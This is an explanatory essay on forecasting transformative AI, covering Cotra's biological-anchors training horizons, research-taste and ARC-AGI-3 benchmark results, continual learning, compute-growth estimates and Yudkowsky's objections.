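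The best outside estimate of the overall effect comes from METR, which found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to AP (2026). However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A doubling is large but well short of the tenfold acceleration in Cotra's example, and automation may not be its only cause.

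### Measuring research taste

Besides writing code, researchers have to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean, a skill they call taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested models on this skill separately from programming.

The benchmark has eight research tasks, such as choosing pretraining data and making models resist hostile prompts. In a published example that is not part of the test, the researcher selects 500 million tokens from a nine-language pool of about five billion to train a small language model that predicts good text as well as possible. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, does all the programming. Each attempt can use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours of computation within 120 hours of real time.

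Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, to work under the same limits with the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. They compared how much computation a model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that, so recent models have become much faster at reaching a good result. The quality of the final results doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

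TasteVal supports the short-horizon view under favourable conditions, where scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and the researcher always knows what counts as success. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried four tasks with the scoring method and validation scores hidden, which is closer to ordinary research. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The models were also at a disadvantage in this comparison because the human baseline had used visible scores.

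The test is also relevant to the worry that automated search finds only easy improvements. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions by novelty. Many combined published methods, and some modified one, but none contained a component new to the literature. Neither did the human experts' submissions, so the tasks may have been too small to require invention. Anthropic argues that new ideas on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind current language models, come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it.

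TasteVal starts from a fixed problem, so it does not measure how well models choose problems. Anthropic has a separate benchmark, TASTE, in which models choose between two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 scored 60% at its highest reasoning setting, while the company estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Models that plan experiments better than experts do may still be worse than experts at choosing which questions to study.

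### Whether computing power limits the gains

Another reader of Cotra's 2022 update objected that labour is not the bottleneck in AI research. The reader argued that many advances came from simple techniques and enormous amounts of computation, and that replacing every researcher with a model would not make computers any faster. If progress is limited by experiments, automating research might speed it up only slightly, and meeting the lower bar would not be enough for a transformative effect.

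The laboratories partly agree. OpenAI says that computing power limits progress and may matter more as other limits ease. In August 2026 its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person, but the company also had more computing power by then, so the increase is not clear evidence that agents can get around the limit.

Taste is a partial answer, because choosing better experiments has a similar effect to having more chips. Jaffe and Sherburn explored the consequences using Tom Cunningham and colleagues' economic model of the conditions under which AI could keep accelerating its own development. In the model, capability is a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

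For progress to sustain itself, each extra point on the index must raise effective research effort by about 15.4%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the work AI already does raises it by about 9% per point, which is too little, but they left out taste. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier doubles every 4.6 points, which adds about 15% per point to the value of experimental compute. If AI ran all the research, this would be enough for most of the range Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the benefit of better researchers.

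The result depends heavily on how much of the research people still do. If a third of research spending goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. The calculation also assumes that taste improves as quickly in large-scale research as in experiments on a single chip. The objection is therefore strongest while research is only partly automated, as it was at both OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026.

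## The view that medium or long training horizons are needed

Cotra shortened her estimate of the horizon in 2022 because she no longer thought the first transformative models had to learn new skills efficiently. People who expect medium or long horizons think her original view was closer to the truth. In their view, important work keeps raising problems that nobody could have put in the training data, and its results often take months or years to appear. Humans cope because evolution and childhood have prepared them, and a model would need comparable preparation.

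### Learning how to learn

People learn from far less experience than neural networks do. Cotra contrasts professional StarCraft and Dota players, who train for a few years, with AlphaStar, which trained on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, and OpenAI's Dota agent, which trained on 7,000 years. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on 300 billion tokens, equivalent to about 3,000 years of non-stop reading, but was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that depends on language.

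Slow learning matters less if developers know in advance what a model will have to do and can collect the training data. In 2020, Cotra did not expect this to be possible for transformative work. A model that replaced workers across the economy would have to learn each new job about as efficiently as a person. A model that sped up research much more than tenfold would have to master new research areas with very little help, because human researchers could not keep up with it.

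Cotra saw two ways to get such a learner. The first was to design a training algorithm that needs few examples, but she thought this unlikely. The standard algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, had not become dramatically more sample-efficient in decades of use. It applies the same simple rule to every piece of data, while a person can reason about what a particular mistake implies. The second was meta-learning, in which slow training produces a model with its own, faster way of learning. Cotra thought this more likely, and it is the reason for the long horizon.

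Suppose a developer makes a small change to a model and wants to know whether it now learns video games faster. The developer can tell almost nothing from a single move. Each data point requires the model to start an unfamiliar game, play long enough to learn it, and then show how well it plays. Cotra's median of several hours is near the middle of the medium scenario.

In 2020 there was no strong demonstration of a model learning a skill that takes a person more than a few minutes to pick up. Cotra's explanation was that the models had been too small, their training horizons too short, or both. She estimated that a model that learns new video games quickly would cost $200 million, which fits this explanation because hardly anyone would pay so much for that ability alone. But the lack of results could also mean that meta-learning doesn't work very well, so it is weak evidence for a long horizon.

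### Evolution and slow feedback

Cotra's argument for horizons of months or years is based on evolution. Bees, mice and crows can learn tricks that their ancestors never needed, and dogs can learn over several months to guide blind people or herd sheep. She infers that natural selection made brains better at learning over hundreds of millions of generations. Selection acts on how many descendants an animal leaves, so it takes about a generation to tell whether one brain is better than another. Generations probably lasted several months or years on average, and Cotra used this as a first guess for the horizon of learning to learn. The argument concerns only the length of each data point, so unlike the evolution anchor, it does not require developers to repeat all the computation of natural selection.

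Cotra called this a naive default, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Evolution could reward an hour of good learning only through its effect on survival and reproduction, whereas an engineer can score that hour directly. One critic observed that someone in 1900 could have made a very similar argument about controlling an aeroplane, since birds had evolved to control their flight. Cotra pointed out that people plan for outcomes much more than a generation away, which suggests that some abilities carry over from shorter periods to longer ones. Similarly, she expected that a large enough network trained on sums of increasing length would probably learn rules that work at any length.

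The AI Futures Project argues that founding a company, leading a political campaign or fighting a war takes years, so a model in a data centre cannot practise any of them a billion times a day. Even playing a ten-hour video game a billion times would take ten billion hours. By adulthood, a person has practised tasks at many timescales, from taking a step to writing term papers and keeping up friendships. Our ancestors also evolved over hundreds of millions of years of long tasks such as seeking mates and avoiding predators.

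However, the group also says that people get through projects of this length one stage at a time. Mark Zuckerberg built Facebook over twenty years, first programming the site, then raising money, then hiring. He needed many skills for shorter tasks, and the ability to learn new ones and choose which to use. Nobody gets to practise twenty-year projects, so the important ability may again be learning efficiently.

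Running a model faster helps with some long tasks. Cotra imagined a model that spends several subjective years, perhaps a few hours of real time, trying to prove a theorem or write a novel before a person judges the result. But running the model faster would not make a company's customers respond any sooner.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can progress. In a debate with Cotra, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), he argued that a model must often learn to handle unusual cases inside organisations doing real work. Developers have to wait for that experience, and people may not want to be the test subjects. Mistakes can also do harm. Narayanan got more use out of research tools that write reports than out of agents that shop on the web, partly because a bad draft does less harm than a bad purchase.

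Cotra answered that skills might transfer from tasks where data is easy to get. After ten million attempts at video games, a model might need only 10,000 long examples of real work, instead of ten million, to become a lawyer or a machine-learning engineer.

The averaging formula for the horizon shows how much compute this would save. Suppose a game takes one hour and a real example takes a working month, or 167 hours. Training on ten million games and 10,000 real examples would give an average length of about 70 minutes. If all ten million data points were real examples, the average would be 167 hours, so transfer would cut training compute by a factor of more than 140. But 70 minutes is still in the medium range, and reaching the short range would require shorter games or feedback during play.

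Narayanan agreed that good transfer would count against his view. He would be most convinced by a real-world skill that a model learned mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. A reliable agent that was too slow and expensive to sell would also persuade him, but he had seen no sign that more computation alone could produce one. Cotra suspected that unreliability came from a few missing abilities, especially noticing one's own errors and learning from limited data. If models gained these abilities, developers might not need to collect experience separately for every kind of work.

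### Continual learning

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so whatever it picks up during a conversation is lost afterward unless someone stores it. Continual learning means continuing to gain skills after deployment, as employees do on the job. In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, gave the lack of continual learning as his main reason for expecting slower progress.

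Patel spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. These are short, self-contained language tasks, and he rated the models five out of ten at them. His human editors became very good by noticing many small things about their work and what his audience liked, but a user can only correct a model by rewriting its instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. No student would learn to play from the notes, however good they became.

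Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also noted that laboratories were paying for training environments that teach models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this would be pointless if models would soon learn on the job, and that if they would not, human-level AI was not close.

Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that training a network to do this would be easy. Patel accepts that, but says that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that workers make a hundred such judgements a day. He argues that building a training programme for each judgement would cost more than it saved.

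Patel's either-or is too strict. He admits that it makes sense to teach common tools once and copy the skill to every user, and a company might do that even if its models could learn Excel by themselves. His better point is that nobody can teach workplace-specific skills in advance.

Patel does not estimate a training horizon. His argument supports a long one only if developers get efficient learners by training models on long learning problems, as Cotra expected. A new algorithm, or a system that keeps adjusting its parameters during use, might provide continual learning without lengthening the horizon. The date of transformative AI would then depend on when somebody finds the method, which the training formula cannot predict. Patel's forecasts are about when continual learning will arrive. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 models would learn any white-collar job as easily and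 quickly as a person. In December he expected the laboratories to release a first version of continual learning in 2026, with human-level learning perhaps another five to ten years away.

### Tests on unfamiliar games

In 2022, Cotra named two results, either of which would have persuaded her that training a model to learn efficiently could take little compute. One was a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game in a few hours. The other was a model that performed well on language tasks after training on no more words than a person encounters in a lifetime.

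She did not count EfficientZero, a system that needed a couple of hours per Atari game to learn, for example, that the paddle moves from side to side. A person sees what is going on and what to aim for in perhaps 15 to 60 seconds. One reader thought the comparison was unfair because an adult has already spent years watching things move and collide.

In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a closer match to her video-game test, a set of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions or stated goal. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules the player discovered earlier. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

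The designers tried to make the games new. They treated two games as too similar if a single program that solved both was less than half as long as two separate solutions. They also checked that a program making up to a million random moves could not beat any level after the first. People can solve every game, usually in a few minutes and at most in about twenty.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, compared with people who are seeing the game for the first time. Reasoning between moves is free. In *Schema* (2026), a paper on a system that plays these games, the formula for a game with L levels, of which the player completes the first k, is:

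Score = the smaller of (1 + … + k) / (1 + … + L) and Σ l × min(1.15, (hₗ / aₗ)²) / (1 + … + L)

The sum Σ runs over the completed levels, l is the level number, and hₗ and aₗ are the numbers of actions that the human baseline and the player needed on that level. Later levels count for more, and wasted moves lower the score sharply. In a six-level game, a player who finishes only the first three levels at human speed scores 6/21, or 29%. A player who finishes all six but takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%.

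ARC Prize first based the human baseline on the second-best tester's result. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made luck too important, because on at least one level an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to finish in the minimum number of actions. Later comparisons use the median tester's result.

Leading models did very badly at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays and the models' reasoning, and found cases where models dropped correct ideas about a game or kept wrong ones. Often a model worked out the effect of a move but misunderstood the game as a whole. By July, the best score on the games reserved for official testing was 7.78%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

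Two months later, models had overtaken people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9% on the reserved games. According to R&D World, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed in one run, and 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100%.

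### What the game results say about the horizon

Much of the improvement came from letting models retain more information. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games roughly tripled from 13.3% when it kept its earlier reasoning and compressed long histories. It solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. Astra similarly scored 99.9% with retained reasoning and a compressed history, but at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only notes it had selected.

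Models can also do much better when a program directs how they use what they know. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write the rules of each game as a computer program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games this way, with no change to its parameters. The researchers reran the games with lower scores at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score, but that can explain only part of the large improvement.

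Some of the early difficulty with ARC-AGI-3 may have come from its visual format. *DiG-bench* (2026) converted five of the games to text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored close to zero on the originals, averaged 29 steps per level on the text versions, while people averaged 47. The text versions are not exact copies, because some of the puzzles depend on spatial layout.

Astra's result comes close to passing Cotra's video-game test and is much stronger evidence than a model picking up a translation pattern from two examples. The main difference is that Cotra asked for a game that takes hours to learn, while ARC-AGI-3 games take people minutes. Twenty minutes is 1,200 seconds, just above the line between the short and medium scenarios. The result is therefore good evidence of efficient learning over minutes, but weaker evidence about skills that take a person a week to learn.

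It also leaves open how the models acquired the ability. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers had trained earlier models on huge numbers of puzzles resembling its previous tests. It notes that Gemini 3 used the tests' colour code correctly without being given it. If developers did something similar with games in 2026, the scores would show that meta-learning works when each data point lasts minutes. If they didn't, the ability probably came from other training, such as programming, as the results of Zeng and colleagues suggest. Neither explanation requires episodes lasting hours or days, so the result favours shorter horizons, at least for skills of this size.

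Models still use a lot of computation to learn a game in so few moves. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, roughly $340 per game. This expense matters little if experience is scarce and computation is cheap, as they would be for a model learning from a company's customers.

The language test has gone less well. GPT-3's 3,000 years of reading was about a hundred times what a person could read by age thirty without sleeping. As of mid-2025, Patel had seen no public evidence that models suddenly needed less data. Cotra and Narayanan discussed a related test, in which a model learns an unfamiliar language from a phrasebook. Cotra found the published attempt unsatisfying because it did not aim at real fluency. She added that outsiders cannot easily confirm that a model is learning something new, because they do not know what was in its training data.

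### Memory and learning on the job

If a model can learn within one long session and write down what it has learned, its parameters may not need to change. Patel agreed that models improve within a session. After he rewrote a few paragraphs of an essay, a model began to make good suggestions for the next one. But he expected summaries to lose too much outside software engineering, where the work is already mostly text. Even in programming, he found that Claude Code would undo an improvement after compressing its history, because the summary had left out the reason for the change.

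The game results partly support his view. Astra lost more than a third of its score when it had to rely on its own notes, though the better arrangement also compressed long histories, so compression need not ruin learning. Written memory can also work well if an agent organises it carefully. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files. They scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, running on a single graphics card for nine hours, with no training on the test games. However, the rules of a puzzle game are much easier to write down than an editor's sense, built up over six months, of what an audience will like.

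Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's first essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that reinforcement learning could work much as people learn on the job, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt regards both as differences of degree that are already shrinking. He also thinks something other than on-the-job learning holds models back on most useful tasks. In mid-2025 they could not match what a human software engineer does in three hours, too short a time for months of accumulated experience to explain the gap.

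### Whether efficient learning has to come first

A co-author of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, replied to Patel that models do learn inefficiently, but that this won't delay transformative AI by much. If automating AI research is enough, as Cotra came to think, automated researchers could invent more efficient learning themselves. He gave a 50% chance that models would learn flexibly during use by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because he expected research to speed up sharply once models could outdo human programmers. *AI 2027* begins with a makeshift version of such learning, in which a developer retrains its model every week, and later every day, on data that includes the model's recent work.

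Patel thinks the plan for automated researchers to solve human-like learning is very implausible. Human researchers have worked on the problem for most of a century, and the automated ones would have to solve it while lacking a learning ability that children have. He also doubts that the laboratories believe in the plan, because they are teaching models skills that automating AI research doesn't require, such as making a consultant's slides.

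The argument about slides is weak because laboratories also need income. Cotra told Narayanan that companies were doing just enough product work to keep investors interested while they aimed at a general system. Narayanan agreed about the aim but thought companies had been forced to do rather more product work than that. Patel's doubt about inefficient learners is harder to answer. Models have become good at choosing experiments in tests with fixed problems, but inventing a new way to learn is a larger and less well-defined task than any in those tests.

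Greenblatt also expects fully automated AI research to come before models learn as efficiently as the best people. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime, and in 2025 he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ FLOP soon, about 3,000 times as much. On this reasoning, a model that learned as much as a person from each unit of computation would be vastly superhuman by the end of such a run, and so far more capable than the first transformative model would have to be.

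## The view that the training horizon does not decide the date

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks the training horizon hardly affects the date of transformative AI, while the cases for short and long horizons both assume it would move the date by many years. In his February 2026 retrospective, he argued that Cotra's forecast was about twenty years too late because she underestimated the growth of effective compute, and that her treatment of the horizon contributed little to the error. Nobody has built transformative AI yet, so "too late" here means later than most forecasters now expect, which is between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

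### How the anchors cancel

Alexander thinks measured task lengths already rule out the short scenario, a claim that a later section examines. He does not think this damages the forecast, because the lifetime anchor and the short scenario make it earlier, while the long scenario and the evolution anchor make it later. Between these extremes is the anchor he considers most plausible, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. He says that this anchor alone would give almost the same forecast as all of them combined.

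The dates roughly support this. The medium scenario alone becomes affordable in about 2044, about eight years before the combined median of 2052, while the short and long scenarios are 27 years apart. The combined median stays fairly close to the medium date because Cotra puts 35% of the probability on each side of the medium scenario.

But the cancellation depends on being uncertain about the horizon. Someone who became confident that short horizons are enough would no longer have longer horizons to balance them, and their forecast would move to the mid-2030s. Alexander's point shows that Cotra's average was stable, not that the true horizon has no effect on the date.

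He also argues that the horizon matters little compared with the total increase in compute required. Training GPT-3 took around 10²³ FLOP, and the medium scenario requires about twelve orders of magnitude more. However, the midpoints of the short and long scenarios are six orders of magnitude apart, which is half of that increase. The horizon can be unimportant only if effective compute grows by six orders of magnitude in a few years.

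### Where the growth estimate went wrong

Alexander's growth figures come from John Crox, who in 2025 compared two forecasts with Epoch AI's data. The forecasts were Cotra's and a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, who extended Cotra's work to let AI speed up its own development. This change moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The table gives the yearly growth in each factor. The first row shows the totals divided by the other factors.

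| Factor | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and hardware prices together | about 2.8-fold | about 2.6-fold |
| Length of training runs | left out | 1.4-fold |
| Better algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 3.6-fold figure is higher than the 2.6-fold growth that Cotra assumed after 2025, probably because she expected spending to rise faster before then.

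Cotra and Davidson forecast spending and prices well, and so came close to predicting the boom in data centres. Most of the error was in the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra started from measurements on image recognition, which gave a rate of only about 1.7-fold a year even before adjustment. Alexander says later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching an old image classifier is an easy task.

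An error in a growth rate compounds. After a little over six years, 10.7-fold annual growth produces a thousand times as much effective compute as 3.6-fold annual growth. Between 2020 and 2026, the effect of the error in Cotra's growth rate therefore became about as large as the difference between two neighbouring horizon scenarios.

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030 for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at intellectual work) when Crox uses Epoch AI's numbers. Faster growth alone moves the model's date for full automation from around 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from lowering the training requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², on the judgement that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. This 5,000-fold reduction is larger than the difference between the medium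 and short scenarios. The 2030 date is therefore poor evidence that the size of the requirement doesn't matter.

Alexander also says that correcting the algorithmic estimate alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. That is true only if one also removes her limit on algorithmic savings, which was a thousandfold in the medium scenario. If algorithms improve threefold a year, developers reach the limit in 2026 instead of 2040. They still need 3 × 10³¹ FLOP of actual computation, which they can't afford until about 2044 under Cotra's other assumptions. Without the limit, the date moves to about 2032. So the corrected forecast assumes both that algorithms have improved quickly, which Epoch AI has measured, and that they will keep improving far beyond the point where Cotra expected them to stop.

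### Converting horizons into years

If effective compute grows g-fold each year, making the training horizon k times longer delays the date when training becomes affordable by log k / log g years. A thousandfold longer horizon therefore adds 5.4 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 2.9 years at 10.7-fold growth. The short and long midpoints differ by a factor of a million, which doubles both delays.

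Training compute has since grown even faster than in Crox's comparison. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth at fivefold a year since 2020. Combined with threefold algorithmic progress, that is 15-fold growth in effective compute a year. The same source reports slower growth in the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter (2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023) and in the computation that a dollar of AI chips buys (1.49-fold a year).

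| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Delay from a thousandfold longer horizon | Delay from a millionfold longer horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute grows fivefold, algorithms threefold | 15-fold | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| Crox's measured growth | 10.7-fold | 2.9 years | 5.8 years |
| Training compute grows only as fast as chip sales, algorithms threefold | 7.5-fold | 3.4 years | 6.9 years |
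| Spending stops growing, algorithms threefold | 4.5-fold | 4.6 years | 9.2 years |
| Cotra and Davidson's assumptions | 3.6-fold | 5.4 years | 10.8 years |
| Spending stops growing, algorithms 1.3-fold | 1.9-fold | 10.5 years | 20.9 years |

Alexander's view holds up well in the top half of the table. If growth continues at the measured rate, even a millionfold error in the horizon moves the date by less than six years, which is small compared with the disagreements between forecasters. In the bottom row, the same error moves the date by two decades.

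There are good reasons to expect slower growth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the computing power of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total grew threefold. If two companies started with 20% of the total and grew fourfold a year while the total grew threefold, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. To sustain fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

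Longer training runs will also stop adding to the growth in training compute. They have contributed about a third of that growth since 2018, but Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, a length beyond which it makes more economic sense to start later with better chips and methods.

A slowdown in computing growth could also slow algorithmic progress. Carl Shulman argued in 2021 that much progress in software comes from more hardware, because researchers can run more experiments and use methods that work only at large scale. If he is right, the table's row with flat spending and threefold algorithmic progress is optimistic, and the bottom row is a better guide to a long slowdown.

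Alexander tested slower growth in Cotra's spreadsheet for his 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*. He cut the spending limit from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, slowed the economy and the fall in hardware prices, sped up algorithms, and changed the weights of the anchors. The combined median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But the long-horizon scenario, taken alone, had a 40% chance of becoming affordable by 2100.

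### Where the training runs of 2026 stand

The effect of a slowdown depends on how large training runs already are. The largest that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra had predicted 4 × 10²⁶ for 2025, so she was almost exactly right about physical computation.

The capacity of data centres puts an approximate upper limit on the compute of a training run in 2026. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could do about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took. Lee expected another site, Colossus 2, to have more than twice that capacity by the end of 2026. GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so a run of similar length at Colossus 2 could use about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

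A reasonable round figure for the largest training run of 2026 is 10²⁷ FLOP. Most models use much less. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays Anthropic's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. A commenter replied that the largest ones, such as Claude Mythos, probably took more.

To compare this run with Cotra's anchors, we have to convert its compute into the FLOP that a developer would have needed with 2020 algorithms. Six years of threefold annual progress multiply it by 729, which gives about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The range from Grok 4 to the capacity of Colossus 2 becomes roughly 4 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The assumed rate of algorithmic progress affects the result more than the uncertainty about the run itself. At the 1.3-fold annual progress that Cotra and Davidson expected, the same run would be equivalent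 to only 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The next table compares 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with the lifetime anchor and the three scenarios, whose medians are set a thousandfold apart. The first set of dates assumes 10.7-fold growth throughout. The second assumes the same growth until the end of 2029, then the 1.9-fold growth of the slowest case above.

| Estimate | Median requirement | Compared with the largest run of 2026 | Date at steady growth | Date with a slowdown after 2029 |
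|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 10²⁸ FLOP | 70 times smaller | already passed | already passed |
| Short scenario | 3 × 10³¹ FLOP | 40 times larger | 2028 | 2028 |
| Medium scenario | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 40,000 times larger | 2031 | 2035 |
| Long scenario | 3 × 10³⁷ FLOP | 40 million times larger | 2034 | 2046 |

With steady growth, all three scenarios fall within about six years of one another. With a slowdown, the long scenario arrives 18 years after the short one, so the horizon again has a large effect on the date. Even the steady case relies on a generous assumption about algorithms. Reaching the long scenario by 2034 would require them to have cut the computation needed nearly five-million-fold since 2020, far beyond Cotra's ten-thousandfold limit for that scenario.

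### If transformative AI arrived near the present level

A training run of 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be only slightly larger than those of 2026. If a 32-second horizon requires 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, or about 9 × 10²⁹ per subjective second, then transformative AI from such a run would imply a horizon of just under a second. This is close to the GPT-N anchor that Cotra added in 2022, and far below the genome anchor, the evolution anchor and the medium and long scenarios.

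A transformative model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would not by itself show that the short-horizon view was right, because the formula could have been wrong in other ways. Cotra assumed a network with about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Training usually takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, so 10²⁷ FLOP would be enough to train a network of that size on only about 6 × 10¹¹ tokens, a thousandth of the data points in her formula. The model would almost certainly have been a much smaller network.

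A smaller network can offset the extra compute that a long horizon requires. Because training compute scales as F^1.8, where F is the FLOP per subjective second, dividing F by 46 reduces training compute as much as dividing the horizon by 1,000. Early arrival would therefore show that the product of the inputs was too high, but not which input was overestimated.

Counting algorithmic gains from 2020 is also a problem. The commenter David Schneider-Joseph noticed that Cotra set the model's efficiency relative to the brain by comparing human inventions with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons had nothing to do with the machine learning of 2020 and would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later. If so, nothing ties the estimate to 2020, and multiplying today's runs by exactly six years of progress is somewhat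 arbitrary. Alexander passed on the point in *Open Thread 422* and wondered whether everyone had missed it.

### Yudkowsky's objection to the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to found the field of AI safety, rejected all of Cotra's anchors in December 2021. He thought that developers would reach AGI by a different route from the one her calculation described, and that the computation needed for her route was therefore little help in predicting the date.

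Yudkowsky's historical example was Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010. It did not, although Moravec was right about the growth of computing power to within two years and his estimate of the brain's computing power was only about a hundred times lower than Carlsmith's. Cotra could answer that Moravec had left out the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky thought the omission showed that Moravec didn't know how an AI would use computation, and that Cotra didn't either. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. People see at once that brains and computers use energy differently, and he thought they would see the same about computation if they understood it as well as they understand energy.

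He found Cotra's allowance for better algorithms inadequate because he expected different methods, not faster versions of the same one. If algorithms merely double in efficiency every two to three years, a researcher using the methods of 2006 should be able to match any AI system of 2021 with about fifty times as much computation. He found this absurd because researchers in 2006 were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers.

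Yudkowsky expected new methods to need less computation than deep learning, though in principle they could need more. He expected them to become less like evolution, which he saw as blind search, and more like childhood, which he saw as an intelligent system making the most of its experience. Such methods would bring transformative AI earlier than Cotra forecast, whatever horizon she chose.

Karnofsky, then running Open Philanthropy, replied to the comparison with watts that he would want to see a forecast based on power if AI had steadily improved as it used more power and its power use were now approaching the brain's. AI has improved steadily as it used more computation. He also doubted that a new paradigm was likely to take over by 2040, since deep learning had produced most breakthroughs for nearly a decade.

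Mark Xu, another defender, replied to the problem of old methods by suggesting that each algorithm uses computation well only up to some scale, and that new algorithms mainly raise that limit. In his account, researchers tend to find new algorithms soon after the hardware becomes available, so computation can still predict progress. Paul Christiano, who helped Cotra with her report, gave figures from chess. Modern software would have let the winner of the 1995 computer championship play as well with about a fiftieth of the computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of that computation more than a thousandfold. But no practical amount of hardware would have brought 1995 software up to the standard of 2015.

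Christiano's last point supports Yudkowsky more than it supports Cotra. If 2020 methods could not match a 2026 model at any scale, then "7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms" does not describe a training run anyone could have done. The figure can still measure progress, but only while progress stays smooth.

### The argument in 2026

Alexander thinks AI progress has mostly stayed smooth. The paradigm shift that Yudkowsky expected has not come, and larger training runs have continued to improve models predictably. He gives Yudkowsky credit for a different argument, that AI would come before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because researchers found something better in the meantime.

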